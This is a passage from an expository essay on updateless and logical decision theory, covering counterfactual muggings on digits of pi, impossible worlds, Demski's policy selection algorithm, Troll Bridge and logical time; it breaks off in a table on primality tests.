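Demski admits that the choice of sequence plays much the same role as a prior. If a fraction q of the digits in the sequence are even, the average payoff from paying equals the expected payoff for an agent whose prior gives an even digit probability q. Restricting the sequence to even digits is like assuming that Omega only plays when it will win. Yet an agent asked for $100 on an even digit is in the same situation whichever sequence its designer had in mind.

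It might be possible to guarantee good results on several sequences at once, but only if none of them is part of another. The even digits are part of the sequence of all digits, so the agent has to choose between them. Demski suggests using the broader sequence unless there is some reason not to, but doubts that anyone will find a universal sequence that settles the choice. The suggestion works for pi, but it gives no obvious point at which to stop broadening the sequence. A still broader sequence could include muggings on whether 2 + 2 is even, and it is unclear why those should count for less.

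Someone who refuses to pay can again object that an agent facing a single mugging doesn't collect the winnings from a series. Demski intends each problem to stand alone and uses the average only to choose well in each one. So the average is a reason to pay only if the agent already accepts that outcomes on other digits should count towards its decision about this one.

The theory also needs a finite list of strategies, and it doesn't account for the lasting effects of any single decision, so it can fail badly if one early choice affects every later problem. Demski later preferred policy selection. He notes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that it gets similar behaviour without having to place the problem in an arbitrary sequence.

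## Can an agent coherently care about logically impossible worlds?

A logical prior that gives the wrong parity a weight of one half would make an agent pay. But it's unclear why that weight should still count once the agent has calculated the digit. In a 2012 post on whether logical probabilities should be updateless, Slepnev suggested that a logical prior might record how much the agent's creator cares about each mathematical possibility. Calculating the digit can change the agent's beliefs without changing what its creator cares about, so the weight could still count.

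### Degrees of caring

Slepnev took the idea from ordinary priors, which on this view measure how much the agent's creator cares about each way the physical world might be. An updateless agent's choices depend only on each world's weight in the prior multiplied by the utility of what happens there. Suppose an agent thinks heads is 25% likely but values a dollar three times as much if the coin lands heads. Heads then counts for 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and tails for 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the agent chooses as if it gave even odds and valued all dollars equally. On this view, someone who pays on tails only has to care about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, without having to believe that it might have.

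Slepnev called extending this to mathematics a "very tall order". After calculating that 2 + 2 = 4, the agent would still have to care about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 and accept bargains that help its copies there. But his argument about the successor program seemed to imply that any AI that bets on digits of pi must care about such worlds. The AI has to keep whatever weights its creator chose, even if the choice was arbitrary.

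One commenter called the proposal a type error. Mathematical statements describe structures, such as the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. An agent can care about a structure, but "the digit is odd" is only part of a description. The commenter thought there might be a prior over structures instead. Such a prior wouldn't help in the mugging, because if the digit is even, there is no structure satisfying the axioms of arithmetic in which it is odd.

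A related objection in the case for refusing was that an agent learns from a calculation which worlds exist, not where it is among them. A commenter illustrated this with boxes and calculators. If a box is empty in some worlds and full in others, an agent that looks inside learns which of these worlds it might be in. A working calculator shows the same answer in all of them, so an agent that reads it learns about the whole collection. Another comment compared this to learning more about one's own utility function. An agent that refuses after calculating the digit may then care about the same things as before, and have discovered that they don't include any odd-digit worlds.

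Nesov had argued the opposite in 2009. He held that an agent shouldn't update on its own calculations, because it learns from them about itself and the effects of its actions, not about what is possible. An agent can plan for a situation that later turns out to be impossible, and those plans can affect what happens to it elsewhere. This happens in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, but not in a mugging on a digit that the agent knows is even.

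Someone else in the 2012 discussion tried to justify cooperation without impossible worlds. In Dai's problem about the paperclip and staple maximisers, there may be many real universes where similar agents play similar games. If staple maximisers control about half of them, a paperclip maximiser that hands over its universe can expect to gain paperclips elsewhere. The commenter noticed that this works only because paperclips have nothing to do with pi. An agent might instead want pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit is odd. The digit is the same in every universe, so there may be no universe where that agent's position is reversed.

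### What is an impossible world?

Philosophers introduced impossible worlds to describe people who don't know all the consequences of what they know. Jaakko Hintikka had argued since 1962 that a person knows a claim if it holds in every world compatible with their knowledge. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so this analysis makes everyone logically omniscient. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, Hintikka (1975) accepted that real people obviously aren't omniscient and responded with "impossible possible worlds", which are logically impossible but seem possible to a person who hasn't noticed the impossibility.

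The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) gives several definitions of an impossible world. The broadest is a way things could not have been, and the narrowest is a world where some sentence and its negation both hold. One common approach treats a world as a set of sentences, which can include "the digit is odd" without including everything that follows from it. If the digit is actually even, an odd-digit world has to leave some consequences out, or it would contain every sentence, including both "Omega pays" and "Omega doesn't pay".

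It is hard to say which consequences to leave out. Some philosophers accept "open" worlds, which need not obey any rule of inference except that A follows from A. Critics reply that with so few constraints, we might as well model a person's knowledge with an arbitrary list of sentences. An agent deciding whether to pay has the same problem. In one open world with an odd digit, Omega rewards agents that would pay, and in another it rewards agents that would refuse. The agent can give weight to either world without contradicting itself, so coherence alone doesn't determine whether it should pay.

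The philosopher Mark Jago would exclude obvious impossibilities. He thinks a world where Fermat's last theorem is false can be possible for all someone knows, but a world where 0 is 1 can't be. This resembles the MIRI workshop's proposal to accept theories with no short contradiction. It has a similar weakness, since the length of a proof is a poor guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

Philosophers also disagree about whether impossible worlds exist in the same way as possible ones. Graham Priest sees no good reason to treat them differently. Francesco Berto has proposed that possible worlds are real and concrete, while impossible ones are abstract constructions out of them. On Berto's view, an agent could pay on a physical coin because the heads world is concrete, and refuse on the digit because the odd-digit world isn't. This would answer Leong's question about why an unreal world should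 count only if it is consistent. But it requires the agent to believe that every possible world is as concrete as its own. If merely possible worlds are abstract too, the agent loses this reason for treating the coin and the digit differently.

### Probabilities for impossible worlds

In 1967, Savage suspected that trying to remove logical omniscience from his theory would lead to paradox, but said he couldn't prove it. That same year, Hacking proposed replacing logically possible worlds with worlds that a particular person has not ruled out.

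Hacking's standard changes which bets the Dutch book argument rules out. Suppose the digit is even, and someone who hasn't calculated it pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is odd. They lose 50 cents in every logically possible world, so the purchase is irrational by the standard argument. It is acceptable by Hacking's standard, because the buyer hasn't ruled out the world where the ticket wins. Buying tickets on both parities for 60 cents each is still a mistake, because the buyer loses 20 cents whichever one wins. The buyer's probabilities for the two parities must therefore add up to 1, but they can both be one half.

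So an agent can coherently give an odd digit a probability of one half before it does the calculation, but the same standard requires it to drop that probability afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Pettigrew's "personally possible worlds" as those that a limited reasoner has not yet ruled out. In a model by Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper, agents likewise discard impossible worlds as they take more reasoning steps. These theories describe how to update on a calculation. A logically updateless agent has to keep giving weight to a world after ruling it out, and the need to describe ignorance is no reason to do so.

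The economist Barton Lipman came closer to Slepnev's idea by inferring impossible worlds from what people prefer. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), he imagines a choice between $100 and a box. The box contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has a certain value, and $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit doesn't have that value. A logically omniscient agent knows that the box contains $200, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit might give the value a 10% chance. If they cared only about the average payoff, they would be indifferent between the box and $180. This indifference shows that they give a 10% weight to a mathematically impossible world. Lipman considers such worlds no more ad hoc than probabilities and utilities, which economists also infer from preferences.

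Lipman took this approach because he saw three difficulties with putting impossible worlds into the theory from the start:

1. There are too many of them. To represent bets on each of the first 10,000 digits, the theory needs at least 100,000 states of the world, although only one is truly possible. The agent must then have preferences over a vastly larger set of options.
2. Some are very strange. If a person knows how to multiply but hasn't noticed that 200 × 1 = 200, the theory needs a world where this is false.
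3. The agent needs sensible preferences after learning nonsense. For example, it might have to choose between envelopes a, b and c after learning that a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

The designer of a logical prior can't easily avoid these difficulties, because the agent needs the prior's weights before it makes any choices that could reveal them. Lipman's conditions also exclude agents with a fixed amount of time to think. Such an agent might be able to get from the definition of pi to a half-finished calculation, or from the half-finished calculation to the digit, but not from the definition to the digit. The conditions don't allow this pattern, although it naturally describes an agent that treats the digit like a coin flip.

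### What would be true if the digit were odd?

The agent also needs to know what would happen in an odd-digit world. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the closest possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional is true whatever B is. If the digit is even, then "if it were odd, Omega would pay $10,000" and "if it were odd, Omega would pay nothing" are both true, so the agent can't use them to choose a policy.

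Timothy Williamson defends the standard theory in *Counterpossibles* (2018). He argues that conditionals with impossible premises seem to differ in truth because people judge them by a fallible rule of thumb, which is to suppose the premise and ask whether they would then accept the conclusion. He compares these conditionals to general statements about things that don't exist. If a room is empty, "everyone in the room is asleep" and "everyone in the room is awake" are both true, though that sounds odd.

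*Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses a case much like a false digit of pi, in which someone who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7 believes that they answered "13". It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, they would have got the sum wrong, and false that they would have got it right. Williamson replies that such judgements don't hold up under further reasoning. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on down to 0 = 1, so someone who gave 0 right answers would have given 1.

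The same reasoning applies to Omega's reward. The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. If we suppose it is 7, calculating the digit still gives 8, so 8 = 7. Subtracting 7 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by $10,000 gives $10,000 = $0, so the reward for paying equals no reward. An agent that wants to use this supposition has to stop the reasoning before the last step.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno answer Williamson by asking whether the original supposition still applies at the end of his argument. If it doesn't, we should consider ordinary worlds where someone gave 0 right answers, and in those worlds 0 isn't 1. If it does, the conclusion is only that if 0 were 1 and someone gave 0 right answers, they would have given 1, which seems true and harmless. This answer keeps the false arithmetic from affecting ordinary questions, but an agent can't learn from it what Omega would pay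 in a world where the false arithmetic still applies.

Some impossible suppositions are easier to reason about than others. The philosopher Hartry Field pointed out that we can say sensible things about what would follow if the axiom of choice, a standard assumption in set theory, were false. We can't do this for the supposition that there is no number 17, mainly because it doesn't indicate what alternative mathematics to use. Mathematicians have worked out set theory without the axiom of choice, and the axiom's negation doesn't contradict the other standard axioms. Nobody has a consistent arithmetic in which a digit of pi is different, so supposing a different digit seems more like supposing there is no number 17.

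Soares and Fallenstein give an example closer to computing. P = NP is the claim that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. It seems reasonable to say that internet cryptography would fail if P = NP, even after a proof that P ≠ NP. But in formal logic, a false premise implies every conclusion equally well. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would explain why some of these conclusions seem reasonable and others don't, but they doubted that a satisfactory general method exists.

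Philosophers have no agreed way to rank impossible worlds by closeness to ours, which makes it hard to apply the natural proposal of considering the closest one, as Stalnaker and Lewis do with possible worlds. Some comparisons seem easy. A world where every sentence is true seems further from ours than a world where only one T-shirt is impossibly both black and white all over. But in the mugging, the closest odd-digit world might be one where only the digit changes and the agent's calculation still gives an even result, or one where the calculation changes too. These two worlds correspond to different versions of Omega's code surgery, and an agent that checks the digit may get different payoffs in them.

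Williamson's argument is about the meaning of "if" in English, so a designer could accept it and still program an agent to use the rule of thumb. But if Williamson is right, there is no fact about what Omega would do in an odd-digit world, so the rule can't be right or wrong about it. The designer would have to choose the payoffs in that world as well as how much the agent cares about them.

### An agent that recognises the false digit

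*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that agents don't need to care about impossible worlds at all. The author, the sceptic who held in 2018 that these worlds don't exist, considers a mugging on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid on a 0. An agent that gives a 1 probability p therefore values the policy of paying at

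2 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 3p − 1

dollars, and refusing at nothing. At even odds, paying is worth 50 cents.

The sceptic's agent uses a universal inductor that has run without limit and has conditioned on enough early digits of pi to predict the distant one. If the digit is 1, p might be 0.999. Paying then has an expected gain of almost $2, and the expected loss from really having to pay is only a tenth of a cent. If the digit is 0, p is close to 0 and the agent refuses. When Omega imagines a 0 in place of a real 1, the agent still knows that the digit is 1. It recognises that it is in a counterfactual and pays, so the real agent gets $2.

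| Policy | If the digit is 1 | If the digit is 0 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $2 | −$1 | $0.50 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if p is high, and Omega leaves p unchanged | $2 | $0 | $1 |
| Pay only if p is high, and Omega's edit makes p low | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent recognises the counterfactual with probability c, paying only when p is high earns c dollars on average. This beats always paying if c is above 0.5. With Nesov's stakes, the agent must be more than 99% confident that its check will work. The sceptic's argument for relying on the calculation is therefore much stronger with a prize of $2 than $10,000.

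The traders in a universal inductor calculate pi in too many ways for Omega to change them all cleanly, which is a problem for the objection that the calculation would also give a different result in a world with a different digit. Asking what an agent would do in an impossible world makes even less sense for some agents. If an agent chooses its policy with the singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table of numbers into simpler parts, it seems meaningless to ask what the agent would choose if no such decomposition existed.

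Omega could still edit the most obvious calculations and leave the rest alone. The sceptic compares two inductors when the real digit is 1. Inductor A calculates pi mostly by obscure methods that Omega leaves alone, while inductor B uses methods that Omega edits. When Omega imagines a 0, A expects a 1 and pays, but B expects a 0 and refuses. In reality, Omega rewards A and gives B nothing. The two inductors use the same decision rule and differ only in how they calculate, so the sceptic considers the problem unfair.

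An agent that knew which calculations Omega would edit could rewrite itself to pay whenever it found signs of that edit, but this works only if Omega examines the agent after the rewrite. The sceptic thinks that otherwise Omega is tampering with the agent's prior, and that the agent can't be expected to have a good policy for every prior someone might give it. If a predictor simulated a person who was convinced that the moon was about to hit the Earth, the real person probably couldn't control what the simulation did.

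The sceptic concludes that these problems are about controlling the predictor's computation, not about caring what happens in impossible worlds. The sceptic also finds it inelegant that the caring weights, which are supposed never to change, do change when an agent considers a policy. The agent gives no weight to worlds where it follows a different policy, and increases the other weights to compensate. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because every agent that compares options has to set aside the others while it evaluates each one.

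### Can the agent always know the digit?

A commenter replied that the argument ignores the condition that Omega is supposed to choose a digit the agent can't predict in advance. A digit can be distant enough that no logical inductor could calculate it in time. The sceptic's agent escapes this condition because a sufficiently powerful universal inductor expects the true digits of pi to continue, as *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* also points out. But at every stage there are digits that the inductor can't yet predict, even though it will eventually be able to predict each of them.

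The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that first considers the mugging after it can predict the digit. Before that, p is about one half and paying is worth 50 cents. The agent hasn't ruled out either value of the digit, so it can choose to pay without caring about a world it knows is impossible. Whether it should keep to that choice after calculating the digit is a separate question.

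The version without editing, in which Omega forecasts the agent's choice before anyone can calculate the digit, raises this question directly. The sceptic's description partly fits this case, because the agent's policy does control Omega's forecast. But the forecast brings the agent money only if the digit is even, and the agent has to pay only if it is odd. Write w for the weight that the agent gives to an even digit. The value of a policy is then

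w × (payoff if the digit is even) + (1 − w) × (payoff if the digit is odd)

The agent's control over the forecast affects the first payoff but not the weight w. If the agent sets w to zero after calculating that the digit is odd, that control becomes worthless and the agent refuses to pay. To pay, it has to keep the weight it had before the calculation or follow the policy it chose using that weight.

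## How does letting an early stage of reasoning choose the policy work?

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski gave an algorithm for an agent that follows a policy it chose before doing the calculation. He had sketched the idea a few weeks earlier in *Predictable Exploration* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a program. It then runs the inductor for much longer and feeds the later prices into the program, which picks the action.

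### The algorithm

The agent faces an endless series of separate decision problems, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. On problem n, it has time to run the inductor to stage n, the nth day of its market. A function f determines the earlier stage, f(n), at which the agent chooses its policy. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n), which grows very slowly. Writing m for f(n), the agent calculates

bestₙ = argmax over π in Πₙ of E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m, and the agent follows π on problem x ]

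policyₙ = a random member of Πₙ if exploreₙ is true, and bestₙ otherwise

A(n) = policyₙ(Pₙ)

Here Pₙ is the full set of prices at stage n, and A(n) is the agent's action. Each policy π is a program that takes Pₙ as input and returns an action, and Πₙ is the set of policies the agent considers on problem n. U(x) is the agent's utility on problem x, and E_m is an average that uses the prices at stage m. The sentence exploreₙ is true only occasionally, and when it is, the agent tries a policy at random.

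The first line refers to an unknown problem x because n may be too large for the market at stage m to handle. If f is a logarithm to base 2, n has about m binary digits, so sentences that mention n may be too long for anyone to be trading yet. The agent can still consider "a problem for which I choose my policy at stage m" and value each policy on that basis. Demski argues that choosing a policy without referring to n does little harm, because the chosen program can look up sentences about the actual n in the later prices.

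The set of policies has to grow, or it might never include the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose the agent adds a thousand policies that are each worth $10, and the early prices are too high or too low by up to $2. The policy with the highest estimate will seem to be worth almost $12, so the agent will keep choosing policies that are worth less than their estimates. Traders can correct this if they can find the overpriced policies. If the chosen policy is consistently worth δ less than its estimate, a trader can profit by betting against every policy whose estimate is within ε of the highest, provided ε is smaller than δ. But the trader has to search Πₙ in the time available at stage m, which limits how large the set can be. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would work, but didn't calculate one.

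Exploration ensures that the agent eventually finds out what each policy leads to. In the $5 and $10 problem, for example, it sometimes tries taking the $10, sees that this is better, and settles on it. The exploration must never stop entirely. An agent that explores with probability 2^−n on problem n will explore only about once in total. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) points out that a rich enough trader could then keep betting that a good strategy would turn out badly, which would stop the agent from trying it.

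Weak predictors couldn't foresee when earlier inductor-based agents would explore. In policy selection, exploration is unpredictable at stage f(n) but predictable afterwards. One way to arrange this is to make exploreₙ true exactly when its own price at stage f(n) is below a small threshold. Traders at that stage can't reliably predict it, but anyone who can run the inductor that far can check the price. A predictor with somewhat more computing power can therefore see which policy the agent will follow and respond to it. The agent then learns what happens when it follows that policy predictably.

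A policy can be any program, so the agent could choose one that ignores Pₙ and does all its own reasoning. In the cases Demski considered, the useful programs are mostly simple, because the inductor has already done most of the reasoning by stage n. One such program just picks the available action with the highest expected utility.

### Which digits count as coins?

Suppose f(n) is log₂(n), rounded down, and that by stage s the inductor has learned the digits of pi up to position 2^s. On problem 1,000, the agent chooses its policy at stage 9, when it knows the first 512 digits. It acts at stage 1,000, when it knows about 10^301 digits. When it chooses its policy, it is still uncertain about the digits in between, as it would be about coin flips, but it knows them by the time it acts. These numbers are only illustrative, since no real inductor has such a neat cutoff and its beliefs at such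 early stages would probably be useless.

The problem x could be any from 512 to 1,023, because f gives 9 for all of them. For simplicity, suppose they are all muggings on the 10,000th decimal digit, with Nesov's stakes. At stage 9, the agent gives each parity a probability of one half. Paying is worth $4,950, so it chooses a program that pays. By stage 1,000 it has learned that the digit is 8, but the program pays the $100 anyway. If the mugging were on the 98th digit, which is 6, the agent would already know at stage 9 that paying was worth −$100, so it would choose to refuse.

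A different f changes which digits are coins on the same problem.

| f(n), rounded down | Early stage for n = 1,000 | Digits known at that stage | 98th digit | 10,000th digit | Googolth digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂(n) | 9 | 512 | Known | Coin | Coin |
| √n | 31 | About 2 billion | Known | Known | Coin |
| n/2 | 500 | About 3 × 10^150 | Known | Known | Known |

With a slower f, the agent pays in more muggings but chooses its policies with cruder beliefs. Demski accepts this as a real trade-off.

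The agent can also do well in Slepnev's plain bet by choosing a program that pays in muggings and otherwise guesses whichever parity has the higher price at stage n. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor treats its future beliefs as more accurate than its present ones, so the agent can expect the later prices to give the right answer.

### Predictors, blackmail and other agents

In Demski's version of agent simulates predictor, the agent can run its inductor to stage n, but the predictor can only reach an earlier stage, g(n). If f(n) is well below g(n), the predictor can still run the whole calculation that selects the agent's policy, so its prediction will depend on the policy the agent chose.

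Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 × p in the opaque box, where p is its probability that the agent will take only that box. A policy of taking one box with probability p then earns

1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p)

dollars on average. This is highest when p is 1, so the agent always takes one box. If the predictor instead puts in the full $1,000,000 whenever p is at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time. That earns about $1,000,050, because the agent also collects the extra $1,000 on almost 5% of occasions.

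By stage n, the agent knows what is in the box, and conditioning on its own choice no longer changes its beliefs about the contents. At stage f(n), the contents are still uncertain and depend on the policy, so ordinary conditioning compares policies correctly. Demski sees this as a partial answer to the problem of logical counterfactuals. A designer outside a decision problem can substitute different agents and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can't do this once it knows how everything turned out, but it recovers most of the designer's view by going back to an early stage. On this account, the question of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently has no single correct answer, because the answer depends on the stage at which the agent asks it.

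A proof-based agent can't easily copy this method. It could take one box after a very short search, having proved that the predictor would find a proof of this choice. But to use the short search only when appropriate, and think for longer on other problems, it would need to stop early enough that it can prove the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and late enough that it can verify the predictor makes no mistakes. A commenter under *Predictable Exploration* thought it very unlikely that any length of proof meets both conditions, for reasons related to Löb's theorem. A logical inductor can learn from experience that the predictor is reliable, without having to prove it, so the commenter thought it would probably have a suitable range of stopping points.

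Policy selection also depends on the agent not having learned too much by stage f(n). Demski imagines someone who builds an agent to plant flowers, but examines its code first and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant, but it would rather plant than never exist. If it doesn't yet know at stage f(n) whether it exists, it can see that a policy of planting leads to its creation, so it plants. If it can already infer that it exists, from its senses or from axioms about itself, it no longer has that reason to plant when it chooses its policy.

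In "XOR blackmail", the best policy is to refuse to pay. A predictor finds out whether a rare disaster has struck the agent's property. It sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the disaster has happened or the agent would pay on getting the letter, but not both. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter reasons that paying means there was no disaster and refusing means there was one. Paying then seems to cost $1,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so the theorist pays.

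| Policy | If there is no disaster (99%) | If there is a disaster (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | The letter comes, −$1,000 | No letter comes, −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | No letter comes, $0 | The letter comes, −$1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

Neither policy affects the chance of the disaster. Paying only changes when the agent gets letters, and an agent that pays loses an extra $990 on average. At stage f(n), before any letter has arrived, the agent can see this and choose a policy of refusing. In Demski's model, the predictor learns the agent's response from a simulated copy that always receives the letter, even when the real agent doesn't.

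The outcome is less clear when two agents of this kind play the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that predictably cooperates whatever its opponent does gives the opponent a reason to defect. Demski suggests a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. If both players follow it, they push each other towards full cooperation. However, NicerBot isn't stable, because each player can gain by cooperating slightly less. A shrewd opponent could also keep defecting until the agent adopted a more generous policy.

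Demski was more pessimistic in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An agent that commits early does well against opponents that commit later, since they have to adapt to its policy. If both agents try to commit first, each must choose a policy while knowing little about the other, and Demski doubted that this is a good way to coordinate. He suspected that agents can learn to cooperate only if they update on what they work out about each other.

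### Troll Bridge

Policy selection seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge for any f that keeps growing. Demski attributes the argument mainly to his colleague Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. But if it crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should therefore choose to cross, and accept that it will occasionally be blown up when it explores.

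Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses on problem n, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of X by stage f(n).
2. For large enough n, the prices at that stage take such proofs into account, so crossing looks worth 0 and staying looks worth 5. The best policy is then to stay.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. So X is true.
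4. The agent can follow steps 1 to 3, so it can prove that if X has a proof by stage f(n), then X is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X. Once it finds this proof, it stops crossing except when it explores.

The usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, but step 1 requires a proof by a certain stage. Critch (2016) developed a version for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Demski presented the Troll Bridge argument as a sketch and had not checked every detail.

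The agent may have crossed safely many times before it finds the proof. After that, it crosses only when exploring and is blown up each time, so its new experience is consistent with the proof.

A slower-growing f only delays this. One general argument covers every sufficiently large n, so the agent has to find it only once. Suppose the agent finds it at stage 40. If f(n) is log₂(n), the agent stops crossing at problem 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion). If f(n) is log₂(log₂(n)), it stops at problem 2^(2^40), a number with over 300 billion digits. Any f that grows without limit eventually reaches 40. A designer could cap f at 39, but the agent would then have to choose all its policies with the beliefs of stage 39, however much time it had. The mugging is different because Omega can use a more distant digit on each new problem, so that stage f(n) can't determine the coin.

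One objection to Troll Bridge is that the troll simply punishes exploration. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski agrees that this would be unfair to an agent that learns only by trial and error, though such an agent can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic. He finds the problem more troubling for an agent that reasons logically, because it ends up refusing to cross, whatever it believed at first, and only its own reasoning stops it from crossing safely.

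### Can an agent get across?

Christiano doubted the proof in the comments under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth always bet in favour of crossing. If that trader could keep the price of crossing high even after a proof of X appeared, step 2 would fail. Demski replied that the trader would go broke at once in an inductor that assigns 100% probability to every statement as soon as that statement is proved.

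Diffractor examined this possibility in *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), for an agent that uses an inductor to choose between crossing and staying. Diffractor found that the kind of inductor Demski described probably fails. The standard kind apparently can too, because of a loophole in its limits on betting. A trader normally can't risk losing more than it has, but buying shares in a proved statement carries no risk, so the limit doesn't apply. If a proof of X appeared, small traders could buy enormous numbers of shares in X and overwhelm the rich trader.

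Diffractor closed the loophole by limiting how many shares a trader can move at once. Crossing safely is worth $1 and staying is worth 50 cents. A rich trader called the enforcer buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. With a large enough budget, the enforcer can keep the price above 50.5 cents, so the agent keeps crossing. The altered market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, but Diffractor argues that all the theorems in the original paper still hold. The result also depends on an unproved conjecture about gambling, and it requires that the inductor doesn't find proofs about explosions disproportionately early and that the designer includes the enforcer from the start.

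Demski objects that such solutions make the agent respond more loosely to proofs. Responding more strictly would improve its beliefs by every other standard, but here it would lead to a worse decision. He would prefer to distinguish what the agent judges would happen if it crossed from what it expects conditional on crossing. The two should agree in reality, but they could differ inside the hypothetical argument in steps 1 to 3. The agent could then still value crossing at 10 even supposing it had proved X, so the argument would fail at step 2. Demski had not worked out this theory in detail, and none of the proposals in his 2021 post deals with counterfactual mugging.

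### A policy that the agent can't revisit

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick" in the post that introduced it. Policy selection solves several problems at once, but only if the designer chooses f well, and it includes no method for doing so. Christiano asked whether it could do anything that UDT2, Dai's theory about choosing a program to become, could not. Demski didn't think so, but he claimed two advantages for policy selection, which were that it has a precise definition and that f specifies how updateless the agent is.

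The agent can't replace the program it chooses at stage f(n). On problem 1,000 in the earlier example, it chooses a program at stage 9 and can't use the remaining 991 stages to switch to another. The program itself could wait and choose again later, but Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this works only if the agent's early beliefs reflect how unreliable they are, which logical induction doesn't guarantee.

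Policy selection also explains little about reflective consistency. In the basic algorithm, the agent makes one choice per problem and doesn't care about the other problems, so it has no later self to disagree with. Demski considered extending it so that one policy governs a whole sequence of choices. Suppose the agent is running program K and comes to think another program, L, would do better. If L is about as fast as K, the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because K can use the later prices to look up what L would do and do the same. Demski therefore thought one could probably prove some kind of consistency over time. But K will do this only if it is clever enough to consider what other programs would do, and the agent chose K before doing much thinking. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow and still be reflectively consistent, and he thought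 policy selection was unlikely to provide one.

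## How much should an agent compute before it commits?

In policy selection, the designer decides how long an agent thinks before it chooses its policy. If the agent stops too early, it chooses based on poor beliefs, and if it stops too late, it already knows the digit and chooses to refuse to pay. Dai's UDT2 lets the agent decide how long to think, but the agent has to make that decision with the same early beliefs.

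### Logical time

People who work on this problem often talk about logical time, an informal ordering of computations based on which ones depend on or can predict others. The term came out of a conference call between a few researchers. Demski, who wrote up the idea, treats it as an aid to intuition and isn't interested in a formal definition.

One of his examples is a game of chess. A player considers moving a bishop, plays out the next few moves mentally, sees that they lead to a loss, and decides against it. The player's real move depends on how the imagined game went, so it comes later in logical time than the imagined game.

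Another example is Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take them to town only if he expects them to pay him when they get there. In Demski's version the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who predicts the hitchhiker's choice from their face. He can do so because he has learned from other people how faces and behaviour are connected. This general connection comes early in logical time, and both Ekman's prediction and the hitchhiker's eventual choice depend on it.

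A reader extended the example to a case where Ekman has already caught the hitchhiker lying about paying. Repeating the promise is useless because the hitchhiker has just lied. The hitchhiker has to show that they have since thought it through, and that they won't change their mind on the way to town, when they will have plenty of time to think. Similarly, an agent that commits to paying Omega has to keep that commitment whatever it later computes.

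An agent that wants to predict something tries to be later than it in logical time, so two agents that predict each other compete to be later. Being later isn't always an advantage. In the bargaining game, for example, the agent lost out by predicting that the human would write 9.

Demski also gives a toy model in which a program lists every theorem of some theory, shortest proofs first, and a theorem's time is its place in the list. In a counterfactual mugging on a distant digit of pi, the rules of the game appear early in the list and the digit's parity, which serves as the coin flip, appears late. An agent that reads only the early part and then fixes its policy has committed before the parity appears.

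The order is less clear when the agent and the predictor use different axioms, as in Slepnev's version of agent simulates predictor. The predictor comes earlier when ordered by length of proof, but later when ordered by strength of axioms. Demski thinks logical induction merges the two orderings, because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An inductor at an early stage can then predict a much more powerful agent quite well, but it could still be wrong unless it runs the agent's whole computation.

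### A number that may be prime

In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says that an agent should be ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it misses the structure of the problem and does something random. He sees no clear line between the two. His example is a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Many quick tests can raise or lower the agent's probability that the number is prime, and it is unclear how many the agent should apply before it judges the gamble.

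Some figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the number has about 100 digits. Omega asks for $100 if it is composite, and pays $10,000 if it is prime and the agent would have paid on a composite number. If the agent gives a prime probability p, a policy of paying is worth

10,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p)

dollars, which is positive when p is above about 0.99%. Roughly one in 230 numbers of this size is prime. Ruling out 2 as a factor doubles the chance, and ruling out 3 multiplies it by another 1.5.

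| What the agent has worked out so far | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it assumes even odds | 50% | $4,950 | Pay |
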